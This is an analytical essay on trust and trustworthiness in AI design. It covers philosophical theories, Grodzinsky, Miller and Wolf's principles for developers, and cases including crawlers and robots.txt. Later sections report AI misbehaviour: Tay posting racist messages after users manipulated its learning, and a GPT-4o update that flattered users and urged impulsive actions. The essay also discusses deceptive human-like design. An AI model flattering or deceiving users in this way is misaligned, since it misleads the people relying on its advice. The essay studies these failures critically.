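# The ethics of designing AI and robots to be trusted or trustworthy

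## What is trust, and what does it mean to design for it?

The ethics of trust in artificial intelligence (AI) and robots is a branch of applied ethics. It concerns people's dependence on automated systems they cannot inspect, and what developers (the people and organisations that design, build and deploy those systems) ought to do about that dependence. Developers can improve a system until it deserves trust, or they can shape the impression it makes, for example with a warm voice or a confident tone, so that people trust it whether or not it deserves their trust. Most products involve both, and people who write about "trustworthy" technology often confuse the two.

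The subject draws on two bodies of research. Moral philosophers began studying trust seriously after Annette Baier's *Trust and Antitrust* appeared in 1986, and they ask what trust is and when people are right to give it. Psychologists and engineers have published more than a hundred studies of what makes people trust automation, mostly without asking whether "trust" is the right word.

### A hiring tool, trusted or not

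In *Trust in engineering*, the philosopher Philip Nickel imagines a personnel department that starts using AI to filter job applications, a case he based on Google's Hire service. Recruiters used to sift hundreds or thousands of files by hand. They care about fairness and diversity, and to help with this, the tool's makers designed it to ignore each applicant's name, age and sex. Whether the recruiters trust the tool is a separate question from whether it deserves their trust.

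If the tool picks well and the recruiters trust it, they save weeks of reading and the applicants lose nothing. But suppose it picks badly, for instance by marking down career breaks and so rejecting many parents. Recruiters who trust it are unlikely to find out, because they no longer open the files it rejects. This is overtrust, meaning trust that exceeds what the system deserves for the task. It does the most harm to the applicants, who did not choose the tool and may not know it exists.

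The opposite mismatch, distrust of a good tool, does less visible harm. Recruiters either leave the tool unused or save no time because they reread every file it has assessed. If their own reading is less fair than the tool's, applicants lose out in this case too. When recruiters distrust a bad tool, they are right to, and little is wasted beyond the purchase price.

If recruiters are wary of a tool that ranks job applicants, a friendlier interface may win them over without changing the ranking. Correcting the ranking so that it stops penalising career breaks makes the tool better, but the recruiters may never notice. At least for a while, the developer can't tell from sales figures whether a tool that people trust is any good.

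Usage is a poor measure of trust. Everett, Claessens and colleagues, in *Principles for understanding trust in artificial intelligence*, distinguish trusting behaviour from trust, and both from trustworthiness. A recruiter whose manager has made an AI tool compulsory will use it daily even if they think it is rubbish. The philosopher Onora O'Neill (2002) similarly argued in *Without Trust We Cannot Stand* that when people cannot opt out of public goods, their actions are weak evidence of either trust or a lack of it.

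### Trust and reliance

Trust is an attitude of depending on someone or something while accepting vulnerability, whereas trustworthiness is the property of deserving trust for a given task, whether or not anyone gives it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Trust* makes the same distinction. The task matters because people seldom trust anyone with everything. In her talk *What would it really take to 'rebuild trust'?*, O'Neill says she would trust a certain schoolteacher to teach the youngest class to read, but never to drive the school minibus. The hiring tool might likewise deserve trust in hiring warehouse workers but not surgeons.

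Reliance requires less than trust. To rely on a person or thing is to act on the expectation that it will perform, without assuming anything about its motives or duties. In Richard Holton's account, the person relying on it doesn't need to be certain that it will perform, only to plan around the supposition that it will.

Baier distinguished trust from reliance by what people feel when things go wrong. Someone whose alarm clock breaks feels disappointed, but someone whose friend promised to wake them and didn't bother has a complaint against the friend. Trust, she wrote, "can be betrayed, or at least let down, and not just disappointed". People also rely on one another without trust. *The Value of Trust* (Simpson, 2023) repeats Baier's examples, including the comedian, the advertiser and the blackmailer, who all count on other people's reactions. A designer who gives a robot a face because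 people warm to faces relies on users as the advertiser does, while hoping for trust, and not just reliance, in return.

Checking also helps distinguish trust from reliance. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics and Epistemology of Trust* describes a person who trusts a colleague to drive straight home, then secretly follows the car the whole way. That person has stopped trusting the colleague. A little monitoring is compatible with trust, though philosophers have not settled how much is too much. A recruiter who rereads every file is relying on the tool only for a first draft, which is sometimes the right arrangement.

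### What trust adds to reliance

Most philosophers hold that trust is reliance plus something else, but they disagree about what. Baier thought it was goodwill. In *Response to Olli Lagerspetz* (1997), she recalled her first approximation of trust as "accepted vulnerability to another's possible but not expected ill will". On this account, betrayal hurts because the other person turns out not to have cared. There are two good objections to this view. O'Neill observed that a patient may trust a doctor for her professionalism without expecting any particular goodwill. And a confidence trickster relies on the victim's goodwill without trusting the victim.

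Katherine Hawley bases trust on commitment instead of goodwill. To trust someone, in her account, is to take them to have a commitment and to rely on them to meet it. Suppose a colleague always brings too much lunch and someone else gets into the habit of eating the leftovers. If there are none one day, the second person has no grievance. But if the two have been planning their lunches together, and the colleague has in effect undertaken to bring the food, the colleague owes an apology. Hawley's account applies to products more easily than Baier's, since companies routinely make commitments and a buyer can read what a company promised without guessing at anyone's feelings. Whether a machine itself could make a commitment or bear anyone goodwill is a separate dispute.

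Simpler accounts of trust, which Karen Jones calls risk-assessment views, hold that people trust when they judge the risk of relying to be low. Motives matter only as they affect that risk. A recruiter deciding whether to rely on a tool is then like someone deciding whether to take a bet. Let *G* be what she gains if the tool performs, *L* what she loses if it fails, and *p* the probability that it performs. Relying is worthwhile when *pG* > (1 − *p*)*L*, or equivalently when *p* > *L*/(*L* + *G*). If *L* equals *G*, *p* must exceed 50 per cent, and if *L* is nineteen times *G*, *p* must exceed 95 per cent. This *p* is close to what engineers mean by reliability, which *Trust & Trust-Engineering in Artificial Intelligence Research* defines as the probability that an item can perform a required function under given conditions for a stated time.

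Critics reply that all this describes reliance, not trust. Russell Hardin, for example, holds that trustworthy people look after others' interests because they want to keep the relationship going. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the counterexample of an employer who treats the women on his staff well only so that they will stay and he can daydream about them. His conduct is predictable, but the women would not call him trustworthy if they knew his reason. A software company that treats its users well only while they are worth keeping is a milder case of the same problem.

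*Trust as an Unquestioning Attitude*, by C. Thi Nguyen, defines trust as relying on something while putting its reliability out of mind. Nguyen starts from things instead of people. Climbers talk of trusting a rope, and walkers trust the ground when they don't think about it. In a muddy field full of gopher holes, a walker still has to rely on the ground but tests it before each step, so the trust is gone. Trust in this sense is a disposition, which means that it comes in degrees and can survive a passing doubt. People need it because they cannot check everything they depend on. Nguyen also keeps Baier's test, that trust can be betrayed. People do speak of being betrayed by the ground after an earthquake, or by their own shaking hands. He explains that they feel betrayed because they had made the thing part of their own functioning.

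Sanford Goldberg offers a rival explanation for gadgets, that the owner of a dead iPhone feels betrayed by the company that made it. Nguyen answers that a climber wondering about an old rope is not wondering about the manufacturer's intentions, and that the builders of machine-learning systems often do not understand how those systems work. He presents his account as describing one form of trust among several. His account may be the most useful one for design, because software that never gives its users a reason to pause encourages them to stop asking questions, which makes them slow to notice faults.

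Simpson thinks it is a mistake to look for a single attitude that counts as trust, because speakers extend the word to new uses. That seems right, since "trust" could describe several attitudes of a recruiter who uses a hiring tool. The recruiter may expect the vendor to keep its word, have a rough idea of the tool's error rate and, after a few weeks, have stopped thinking about either.

### More trust, or better-placed trust

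O'Neill argues that the aim should be more trust in the trustworthy and none in the untrustworthy, rather than more trust overall. When she gave the BBC's Reith Lectures in 2002, sociologists and journalists were reporting a "crisis of trust" in doctors, police, politicians and other public figures. She said that rushing to place more trust blindly, as small children do, would not cure it, and that adults ought to use judgement. In the later talk she called more trust a stupid aim, and mentioned the people who trusted too much and placed their savings with the fraudster Bernard Madoff. Her argument also applies to a company that finds recruiters wary of its tool, which will be tempted to treat the wariness as the problem.

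Trustworthiness comes before trust. According to O'Neill, people judge whether someone is competent, honest and reliable in the matter at hand, and trust is their response to what they find. An institution cannot rebuild trust by its own efforts, because trust is other people's to give, but it can be trustworthy and provide usable evidence of this to outsiders. For example, O'Neill trusts the shop where she buys her socks because its no-questions-asked returns policy makes it vulnerable to her. Trustworthy people are still sometimes not trusted. In *Onora O’Neill*, an interview with Times Higher Education, she called this "very miserable", thinking of her fellow parliamentarians.

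Simpson lists many findings that link trust to good outcomes: people who say that most people can be trusted report better health, and societies with high trust have stronger growth and less crime. But these are mostly correlations, and they concern trust in other people generally. They do not show that anyone benefits when trust rises and trustworthiness does not. Simpson concludes that trust should normally follow the evidence. The hard cases come from close relationships. Parents may lend a teenager the car, half expecting trouble, because they hope that being trusted will make the teenager more responsible. This reason does not apply to a hiring tool, which will not improve because a recruiter trusts it.

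Trust is calibrated when it matches how well a system performs on each task. Nickel holds that people's trust should be calibrated and that, in some settings, they should also have sound reasons for thinking the system reliable. A recruiter who trusts a good tool on a hunch is right only by luck, which isn't good enough when the decisions affect other people's careers.

### Designing for trust and designing for trustworthiness

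Engineers traditionally had little need to make anyone feel trust in a machine. Drivers crossing a bridge presumed that an engineer they would never meet had designed it with care. Nickel calls this relationship linear but indirect, because the user relies on the engineer through the technology. The collapse of the Quebec Bridge during construction in 1907 killed dozens of workers and damaged public confidence in the whole profession. In a ritual about deserving trust, many newly certified engineers in Canada still pledge awareness of their responsibility to society and receive a ring to remind them of it.

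Online commerce gave designers a new task, creating trust between users, because buyers and sellers were strangers, often anonymous, and some of them cheated. In 2016 Joe Gebbia, a founder of the home-rental company Airbnb, gave a talk called "Design for Trust". According to Simply Secure, he asked the audience to unlock their phones and hand them to the people next to them. He told them that the small panic they felt was what hosts feel the first time they open their home, a feeling Airbnb's design had to help people overcome.

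Designers were by then doing the same for machines, building in perceptual and social cues that research had linked to trust. A trust cue is any feature from which users infer that a system deserves trust, such as a certificate or a friendly face. Nickel quotes advice on "creating trustworthy automation" that Hoff and Bashir collected from the literature in 2015. The advice is to make automation more human-like and polite, and to consider an on-screen character's gender, eye movements and even chin shape "to ensure an appearance of trustworthiness". Chin shape has no effect on accuracy, so the advice helps designers make automation trusted, although it is presented as a way to make automation trustworthy.

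Designing for trust means choosing features because they make users more willing to trust a system, while designing for trustworthiness means choosing features because they make the system deserve trust. The same feature can fall under either definition, depending on the designer's reason for including it. A hiring tool might explain each rejection to help recruiters catch mistakes, or because the mere presence of an explanation reassures them. One practical check is whether a cue would change if the system got worse. A certificate passes if an independent tester would withdraw it, whereas a soothing voice fails because it sounds the same whether the ranking is good or bad. Failing this check doesn't make the voice wrong, since recruiters with a good tool need some way to overcome their wariness, and a pleasant voice may help them try it.

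Three ethical questions follow, about what developers owe, what they may do and what they should aim at. Baier (1994), in *The possibility of sustaining trust*, took it as uncontroversial that betraying trust one has encouraged is a grave moral wrong, and a company that gives its product a reassuring face has encouraged trust. Does it then owe users a product that deserves their trust, and would it owe them that even without the face? Even honest companies with good products face the question of how they may encourage trust. Nickel counts it as deceptive manipulation when an artificial agent copies a user's own face and voice to gain trust, if the likeness neither provides good reasons to trust the agent nor makes it easier to use. Many milder cues also provide no evidence that a system deserves trust. O'Neill's argument suggests that developers should aim for calibrated trust, but a developer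 might also want users to keep relying on a system while never quite ceasing to question it, which in Nguyen's sense would mean not trusting it at all.

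## What did Grodzinsky, Miller and Wolf ask of developers?

Frances Grodzinsky, Keith Miller and Marty Wolf are American academics who have written together about the ethics of software since at least 2008. In *Developing Artificial Agents Worthy of Trust* (2011), they ask how developers should build software that people would be right to trust. They complain that earlier research looked mostly at artificial agents after their release and at the people who encounter them. By the time an agent is released, its developers have already decided whether it can rewrite its own program, how much of its decision-making anyone can see and how thoroughly to test it. Grodzinsky, Miller and Wolf hold the people who launch an agent responsible for what it does, even though an agent that seems to act by itself can hide their involvement.

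Grodzinsky, Miller and Wolf had already argued in *Ethics of Designing Artificial Agents* (2008) that designers remain responsible for the agents they build. The philosophers Luciano Floridi and J. W. Sanders had argued that computers are moral agents, or soon may be, which raised the possibility that a sufficiently independent program might relieve its designer of responsibility. In reply, Grodzinsky and colleagues considered an agent that works from a table of stored instructions. If the agent cannot modify its table, it may still appear to a user to make choices, but the designer sees a device following instructions and is fully responsible for it. Even if the agent can modify the whole table, learn, and form something like intentions, the designer "retains strong moral responsibility".

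Grodzinsky, Miller and Wolf define an artificial agent as a nonhuman entity that is autonomous, interacts with its environment and adapts. Adapting can mean anything from changing the value of one variable to rewriting the program. They accept that something might act as an agent without adapting, but they keep the condition because adaptable agents raise more interesting ethical questions. The hiring tool would qualify if it worked unsupervised and adjusted its ranking based on which applicants the recruiters then interviewed.

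### Six principles of trust

The authors wanted a definition of trust that would cover machines as well as people, so they adapted six principles from the philosopher Mariarosaria Taddeo:

1. Trust is a relation between a trustor, who trusts, and a trustee. Either can be human or artificial.
2. The trustor decides to delegate to the trustee something that matters to the trustor in reaching a goal.
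3. Trust involves risk. The less the trustor knows about the trustee, the higher the risk and the more trust the trustor needs.
4. The trustor expects to gain.
5. The trustee may or may not be aware of the trust.
6. Good outcomes encourage the trustor to go on trusting.

A recruiter who lets a hiring tool reject applications fits this description. She delegates the first round of screening, risks losing good candidates, expects to save time and grows more confident with each good hire. An artificial trustor fits it in a weaker sense. Its "decision" may be an IF/THEN/ELSE statement, and its designer may be the only one who expects a gain. Grodzinsky and colleagues mean behaviour that an outside observer would take for trust, and do not claim that a program experiences trust as people do.

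Most philosophers would consider this closer to a definition of reliance, because it mentions neither goodwill nor commitment and doesn't explain why anyone would feel betrayed. It fits someone who sets an alarm clock, since they hand over the job of waking up, take a risk, expect to gain and worry less each time the alarm goes off on time. That may be an advantage in advice to programmers, who can do something about risk, information and outcomes. But good outcomes can lead to misplaced trust when the trustor sees only the successes, as when a recruiter never opens the rejected files.

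### Eight classes of trust

Grodzinsky and colleagues treat trust like a class in object-oriented programming, where a programmer describes a general class of things and then defines subclasses that inherit its features and add their own. Their general class, TRUST, has the features common to all trust, including the six principles and the influence of social norms and other people's recommendations. Under it they separate face-to-face trust from e-trust, which develops through digital communication. Each of these can have a human or artificial trustor and a human or artificial trustee, which makes eight classes. In their labels, the first letter stands for the trustor, the second for the trustee, and the third for physical (P) or electronic (E) contact.

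| Who trusts whom | Physical contact | Electronic contact |
|---|---|---|
| Human trusts human | HHP: a child trusts her mother to feed her | HHE: two people do business by email |
| Human trusts agent | HAP: a patient trusts a robot in the room | HAE: a recruiter trusts an online hiring tool |
| Agent trusts human | AHP: a robot trusts a person beside it | AHE: a shopping program trusts a human seller |
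| Agent trusts agent | AAP: two robots communicate in sign language | AAE: two web bots exchange data |

Face-to-face trust can involve a robot without a face, as long as the robot is nearby and communicates by something like sound or light. If the same robot communicates by telephone, any trust that develops is e-trust. Cases within a class can still differ greatly. For example, HHP covers both a three-year-old who trusts her mother to feed her and a forty-year-old who trusts an employer to pay his wages. Grodzinsky, Miller and Wolf therefore ask developers to also describe the social and technical setting of the parties and their communication.

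The classification is more a checklist than a theory. In an earlier conference abstract, Grodzinsky, Miller and Wolf give it the "modest goal" of describing more precisely what people had called trust, e-trust or reliance. A good hiring tool and a bad one fall into the same class, so a developer cannot use the model to tell whether an agent deserves trust. It is more useful for noticing who else is involved. A developer who has thought only about recruiters trusting the tool may see from the table that the tool also has to determine how much to rely on what applicants write about themselves.

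### Six things developers must address

Researchers who study trust between people had focused on four traits: benevolence, honesty, competence and predictability. Grodzinsky and colleagues keep predictability and turn competence into reliability. They drop benevolence and honesty as important traits of an agent and add identity, transparency, measurement and testing. They say developers must address all six attributes, in whatever way suits the kind of interaction.

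Larger and more complicated programs have more faults, which makes them less reliable. Making an agent more useful or more like a person usually makes it more complicated. Grodzinsky, Miller and Wolf consider developers directly responsible for reliability, and increasingly so as agents take over important parts of people's lives.

People's habits usually change slowly enough for their acquaintances to keep up, but software can change abruptly. An agent could modify itself several times during one conversation without the human noticing, so past experience is a poor basis for predicting its behavior. Programmers could slow an agent's changes to a human pace, but a fault or an unforeseen situation might make this fail.

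Identity matters because users can learn from their experience of an agent only if they know they are still dealing with the same one. This is easy to know when a program sits on the user's own secure computer and never changes. It is harder when many people share an agent that its developer can update, since some will know the latest version and others a much older one. Grodzinsky, Miller and Wolf ask how much an agent must change before a reasonable person should disregard earlier dealings with it, but they don't offer a cut-off. They also ask whether developers ought to tell everyone affected by such a change, and whether that will always be technically possible.

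They are stricter about transparency. They imagine an agent that refuses someone a loan because of patterns it found in data from a deep recession. The applicant may be able to appeal to a human, or the decision may be final and based on a neural network's analysis that nobody can explain. A neural network is a program that learns from examples by adjusting a large set of numbers, instead of following rules that a programmer wrote. They say people should not trust systems with hidden decision processes, and they want "transparency at best and traceability at least". Traceability means that an investigator can work out afterwards how the agent reached a disputed decision. A company that needs to keep its methods secret could show them to regulators or consultants instead of the public.

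Developers have to measure trustworthiness when they build agents that judge people. A program that shops on someone's behalf should consider the seller's reliability as well as the price. A human shopper can go by a vague feeling, but the program's developer has to specify what counts as evidence of reliability and how much weight to give it. This raises questions of fairness, since an honest seller with few past sales may score badly. Using explicit criteria also produces data on which ones work, and Grodzinsky, Miller and Wolf hope that psychologists and philosophers will learn something about human trust from it.

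Software of even modest complexity is difficult to test. When an agent can modify itself in response to unforeseen circumstances, testers would have to examine programs that do not exist yet. Developers can include safeguards that the agent is not supposed to alter, but Grodzinsky, Miller and Wolf warn that even these "protected" safeguards may be vulnerable.

Of the six attributes, reliability contributes most directly to making an agent deserve trust. The others mostly help people find out whether it deserves trust, and whether it still does after a change. A hiring tool could have a clear version number, published criteria and extensive test results, and still rank applicants badly. That evidence can help recruiters discover the fault, but the developers still have to fix it.

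Grodzinsky and colleagues say only that benevolence and honesty "may be important traits" of the designer. This is easy to defend for the software of 2011. A programmer can make a machine display "I care about you" without caring about anyone, so a user who wants to know whether somebody means well has to look at the people behind the machine. The goodwill Baier describes and the commitments Hawley describes would then have to come from the company that makes the hiring tool.

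### A track record and what it describes

Grodzinsky and colleagues take up, with reservations, a measure of trustworthiness that Taddeo proposes in *Modelling trust in artificial agents*. Taddeo describes artificial agents that deal with one another and always choose rationally. Before delegating a task, an agent divides a candidate's number of successes at similar tasks by its number of attempts, and delegates if the result is above a threshold.

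If the threshold is 0.85, a candidate with 90 successes in 100 tasks has a ratio of 0.90 and passes. Designers can fix the threshold in advance, or the agents can calculate it from the average performance in the system. Taddeo sets it above that average, and never so low that an agent would do better to perform the task itself. By the betting formula in the previous section, 0.85 would suit a task where the loss from a failure is between five and six times the gain from a success.

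The ratio applies to only one kind of goal. An agent may be very good at collecting data about a customer's purchases and bad at keeping the data private. The record doesn't have to come from earlier dealings with the same partner, because agents can pool their experience, as people do when they rate websites. Where there is no record, Taddeo's rational agents don't trust at all. She compares them to Crusoe and Friday, who interact at first without trusting each other. This is hard to reconcile with the principle that less information means more trust is needed, because Grodzinsky and colleagues are describing a person who trusts despite lacking information, which a rational agent in Taddeo's model never does.

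What the agent gains by trusting is freedom from supervising. Taddeo treats e-trust as a property of a relation between agents, such as buying, instead of a separate relation alongside it. In her notation, T(P(A, B, g)) means that trust T affects the way in which A purchases a good *g* from B. A does not thereby trust B to be a good lawyer or a good astronaut. She then estimates the level of trust *y* from the share of its resources *x* that the trustor spends on the task, including on supervision:

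*y* = (1 − 2*x*)³

Trust is at its maximum of 1 when no resources are spent. It is about 0.51 at *x* = 0.1, zero at *x* = 0.5, and −1, or complete distrust, at *x* = 1. She allows other odd powers besides the cube, depending on how friendly the surroundings are. The formula makes sense among machines that supervise whenever supervision is worthwhile. It would be misleading for people, because a recruiter with no time to check the hiring tool would appear to trust it completely.

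Grodzinsky and colleagues object that developers may not succeed in building a rational agent, and that an agent able to change its own program is more doubtful still. Their worry about changes is easy to show with numbers. Suppose the agent with 90 successes in 100 tasks rewrites its program, and the new version succeeds only 70 per cent of the time. Its ratio still stands at 0.90, but that figure now describes a program that no longer exists. If new results simply join the old ones, the ratio after *n* more tasks will on average be

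(90 + 0.7*n*) / (100 + *n*)

which does not drop below 0.85 until *n* reaches 34. By then the agent has failed about ten times, where the old version would have failed three or four times. A longer record makes matters worse. An agent with 900 successes in 1,000 tasks would keep passing for more than 330 tasks after the same change, and would fail about a hundred of them.

Starting a new count after every change would solve this, but only if someone can tell that a change has happened, which is why Grodzinsky, Miller and Wolf care about identity. Even then, the new version begins with no record. If other agents judge it on its first 20 tasks, it needs at least 18 successes to exceed a success rate of 0.85, and a version whose true success rate is 90 per cent would miss that mark about one time in three.

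### The argument for "boringly predictable" agents

From these difficulties Grodzinsky and colleagues draw their most radical conclusion, that developers should restrict self-modifying code and limit the use of neural networks. They prefer agents to be "boringly predictable". They do not set the argument out formally, but it amounts to this:

1. In almost all situations, developers have an obligation to protect the safety of the public.
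2. People can safely depend on an agent only if its past behaviour and its test results are a good guide to what it will do next.
3. An agent that rewrites its program after release may stop behaving as it did before, and its users may not notice.
4. When a neural network makes the decisions, even the developer may be unable to explain or foresee them.
5. Testing and built-in safeguards cannot reliably make up for these problems.
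6. The benefits of making agents as adaptable as people are too small to justify the risks.
7. Developers should therefore severely limit both self-modification and neural networks, and it may be best to avoid self-modifying agents altogether.

Five years later, a Microsoft chatbot called Tay provided a case that fits the argument well. Tay, released on 23 March 2016, was meant to pick up human habits of speech by talking to people on Twitter. Within 24 hours it was posting racist, sexist and anti-Semitic messages, and Microsoft shut it down. Peter Lee of Microsoft said that the team had built in filters and stress-tested Tay under various conditions, and that some users had mounted a coordinated attack. Miller, Wolf and Grodzinsky (2017) reply in *Why We Should Have Seen That Coming* that software which learns from the public always has this kind of weakness. Microsoft may not have foreseen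 the particular attack, they argue, but it should have expected Tay to behave in ways it had not predicted. They quote their 2008 paper, in which they called such ignorance "itself an ethical lapse", one that designers share with buyers, trainers and anyone who deploys an agent.

Miller and colleagues set out four requirements for software that learns directly from the public, and no longer ask developers to avoid learning software. Developers should control the environment in which the software first learns, ideally with volunteers. Law and regulation should protect the public, through something like the review boards that approve university research on human subjects. Developers should be exceptionally open about what they don't know, and should add safeguards, testing and waiting time beyond what ordinary software gets. Miller and colleagues also think that staff should at least have watched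 Tay's output during its first day. They contrast Tay with Candid, a social network whose software learned to classify posts as positive or negative but did not write any, so its mistakes did far less public damage.

Tay is good evidence that letting strangers retrain a system in public is dangerous, but weaker evidence against neural networks themselves. The 2011 claim that their benefits are too small was plausible when the main benefit expected was a closer resemblance to people, but it is much less plausible now. Today's most capable systems are all large neural networks. They write working software, translate, and answer questions across most fields of knowledge. Nobody has achieved this with hand-written rules on anything like the same scale. A developer who followed the 2011 advice literally would have to give up nearly everything people now call AI.

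The argument also treats self-modification and opacity as one problem, though developers can separate them. A neural network can be impossible to understand without modifying itself. The developers of most chatbots fix the network's learned numbers before releasing a version, and users' conversations do not alter them. Testers can therefore examine that version at length, whereas they could not examine what Tay would become. Testing remains hard, because the system's behaviour may still vary with the conversation, stored notes about the user and the tools it can use. But such a system is much less transparent than the software Grodzinsky, Miller and Wolf had in mind. They hoped that the formal nature of software would make machines easier to inspect than people. Engineers can read every number in a large neural network and still not know why it gave a particular answer.

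Predictability and trustworthiness also don't always go together. A hiring tool that marks down every career break is predictable but consistently unfair to parents. A spam filter that never changes will catch less spam each year as senders learn to avoid it. The loan example can also support change, since a program that stopped changing during a recession would keep refusing applicants long after the economy recovered. Predictable faults are easier to find than erratic ones, which is a good reason to want predictability, but sometimes an agent has to change to stay reliable.

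The restriction on neural networks looks too broad as a general rule, but the restriction on unsupervised change still seems right. A developer can let a system learn, then test the result and release it as a new version. This keeps most of the benefit of learning and gives users a version they can identify. How much opacity is tolerable depends on what the system is for. Opacity matters less in a program that suggests films than in one that refuses loans, where the applicant needs a reason that someone can check.

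### Human likeness and deception

Developers often make robots and automated voices more human because they assume that people will trust them more. Grodzinsky and colleagues warn that this could make the agents less reliable and less transparent, so that people end up trusting them less. Human-like features add complexity, which brings faults, and developers who copy human adaptability may also copy human capriciousness.

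The first half of the warning is about trustworthiness and is better supported. The second half is a prediction about users, and it assumes that they will notice the decline. Grodzinsky, Miller and Wolf's own remarks on hidden changes give some reason to doubt that. The warning also needs adjusting for chatbots. A language model gets its human fluency from the same training that makes it useful, so a developer cannot simply remove the fluency and keep the usefulness, though a name, a voice or a flattering manner is easier to leave out.

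Grodzinsky, Miller and Wolf acknowledge that developers have strong commercial reasons to win trust, since people may avoid an agent they don't trust, and that deception is one way to win it. They recommend that developers who would rather earn trust honestly be open about versions and identity. But they describe this as a strategy for "making that AA appear worthy of TRUST" (AA stands for artificial agent). "Appear" is an odd word in a paper about agents that are worthy of trust. Version information is useful because it helps people judge the agent, and it would be just as useful if it made them more suspicious.

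Four years later, in *Developing Automated Deceptions and the Impact on Trust*, Grodzinsky, Miller and Wolf (2015) asked when a developer may build deception into a product and whether trust that comes from technological "enchantment" is warranted. They count a machine's behaviour as deceptive if it leads another agent "to believe or behave as if the machine is human" (as reported by Sharkey and Sharkey, 2021). This test is broad, because people often behave as if a machine is human while knowing that it is not. Grodzinsky, Miller and Wolf treat deception as unacceptable by default. A developer who wants an exception, for a deception that is harmless or does some good, has to justify it case by case.

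They applied this to Tay as well. Users who went looking could learn from its Twitter account that it was a bot, but every message came with a picture of a young white woman. Miller and colleagues call this at least an attempt at implicit deception. In *Behind the Mask*, Miller, Wolf and Grodzinsky (2015) had raised similar concerns about robots that masquerade as human. It is a separate question whether human-like design manipulates people who know they are talking to a machine.

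### Web crawlers and robots.txt

The main real-life example in the 2011 paper is robots.txt, a text file that website owners use to ask crawlers to stay away from certain parts of their sites. Crawlers are programs that search engines send out to visit websites and copy their pages. The file follows the Robot Exclusion Protocol, a voluntary standard from the early days of the web, and cannot block a crawler that ignores it. Grodzinsky and colleagues cite a 2007 survey in which more than 38 per cent of the websites had a robots.txt file, and later research that counted 2.2 million such files. They describe this as "an enormous demonstration of human trust" in artificial agents. Some owners also tried to shame people whose crawlers ignored the file.

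The shaming is better evidence of trust than the numbers. Adding a robots.txt file takes almost no effort, so an owner might do it with little hope that crawlers will comply, much as people put up "no junk mail" signs. Anger at those who break the rule suggests that owners thought they were owed something. They also directed their shaming at the crawlers' operators. Grodzinsky, Miller and Wolf think website owners first came to trust the programmers of crawlers, and only then the programs.

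AI companies have since also used crawlers to collect text and images for training models. Search engines copied pages but also sent visitors to them, so both sides benefited. An owner whose work is used to train a chatbot may get no visitors in return, and may lose some to the chatbot. In 2023 OpenAI published the name of its training crawler, GPTBot, so that owners could refuse it in robots.txt. A refusal works only if the operator runs the crawler under its real name and chooses to comply. In the 2011 paper's terms, a crawler's identity now matters as much as its predictability, and owners still depend on the honesty of its operator.

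### When the developer changes the agent

Grodzinsky and colleagues worried both about agents that modify themselves and about developers' upgrades, which have become the more familiar problem. On 25 April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the main model behind ChatGPT, a chatbot with 500 million weekly users. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the new version aimed to please people, both by flattering them and by "validating doubts, fueling anger, urging impulsive actions". OpenAI began to withdraw the update on 28 April.

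The programmer Simon Willison (2025) noted that the version of GPT-4o in ChatGPT had received five major updates since its launch. Anyone who had used it from the start had therefore dealt with several different systems under one name. Their experience of its advice, like the record of 90 successes in 100 tasks, came partly from earlier versions. A notice about the update would have put users on their guard, but it could not have warned them about the flattery, which OpenAI says it did not intend. Only better testing could have revealed the flattery beforehand. OpenAI fixed the fault by changing the model again, which a rule against all changes would have prevented.

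The episode casts doubt on the decision to treat honesty as the designer's business alone. In *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI promised more guardrails to increase honesty, among other remedies. Most people would call it dishonest for a chatbot to tell them what they want to hear, even if nobody at the company meant to deceive anyone. The fault could instead be classified as unreliability, since the chatbot is failing to give sound advice. Either way, developers have to design against it and test for it, so honesty, or some substitute for it, belongs on the list for any system that makes statements to people.

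In August 2025 OpenAI launched GPT-5 and removed several older models from ChatGPT, including GPT-4o, with what Willison described as "no deprecation period at all", so users had no time to prepare. SiliconANGLE (2025) reported that thousands of users complained, some because they found GPT-5's answers worse. Within days OpenAI restored GPT-4o for paying subscribers, and its chief executive, Sam Altman, promised "plenty of notice" if the company ever removed it again.

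This time users knew that the agent had changed, but they had no say in it. They also had a new difficulty identifying the agent, because GPT-5 was more than one model, with a component that chose which one handled each question. That component failed for part of a day, and Altman, quoted by Willison, said that GPT-5 "seemed way dumber" as a result. A user who concluded that GPT-5 was unreliable may have been judging the wrong model. Altman said that OpenAI would make it clearer which model was answering, which is close to what Grodzinsky, Miller and Wolf had recommended in 2011.

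Advance notice would have been useful to the people who wanted GPT-4o back, whatever their reasons, because it would have given them time to compare the two models on their own tasks before they had to depend on the new one. Their protests do not prove that GPT-4o deserved their trust, since some of them may have liked its manner more than its accuracy.

### The authors' own revision

The three returned to the subject in a handbook chapter, *Trust in Artificial Agents* (Grodzinsky, Miller and Wolf, 2020), and then revised their model for chatbots in *Generative AI and Its Implications for Definitions of Trust* (Wolf, Grodzinsky and Miller, 2024). There they concede that several of their 2011 assumptions no longer hold. They had expected artificial agents to represent risk and trust explicitly, as Taddeo's agents do with their ratios. But a chatbot may behave as if it trusted someone merely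 because it learned to imitate such behaviour from its training data, and a programmer may find no number inside it that stands for trust. They revised their principles to reflect this, and to allow that an agent's "expectation of gain" may come partly from its training data and that a human trustee may not know whether the trustor is a person or a machine.

The model has grown from eight classes to twelve. The four new classes cover electronic contact in which one party cannot tell what the other is, and Grodzinsky, Miller and Wolf mark the unknown party with a question mark. They consider this kind of trust riskier than trust in a partner of a known type. They mention an employee of a multinational company who paid out 25 million dollars after a video call in which everyone else was a deepfake, an AI-generated imitation of a real person. He would have placed the call under HHE, people trusting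 people, but he did not know whom or what he was trusting. They also suggest that a professor teaching online may reasonably begin by trusting students less than a professor who meets them in a classroom would.

Wolf and colleagues add developers and training data to their diagrams of trust in an artificial agent, but do not repeat the demand to limit neural networks. The line from the user to the developers is dotted because people who trust an agent may not realise they are also trusting those who built it. Developers are involved, they write, even when "they would rather not be". On this view, a recruiter who thinks she trusts only the hiring tool is also trusting the company behind it and the past hiring decisions from which it may have learned. Wolf and colleagues do not say how much of her trust the tool itself could deserve.

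## Can a machine be worthy of trust, or only its makers?

In 2019 a group of 52 experts advising the European Commission published its *Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy AI*. The guidelines apply the word "trustworthy" to the technology itself, as well as to the organisations behind it and the social setting in which people use it. One member, the philosopher Thomas Metzinger, immediately objected in a newspaper article, reposted in part as Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Expert commentary*. He called the idea of trustworthy AI "conceptual nonsense", arguing that only humans can be trustworthy or untrustworthy. He still thought the guidelines were the best in the world on the subject.

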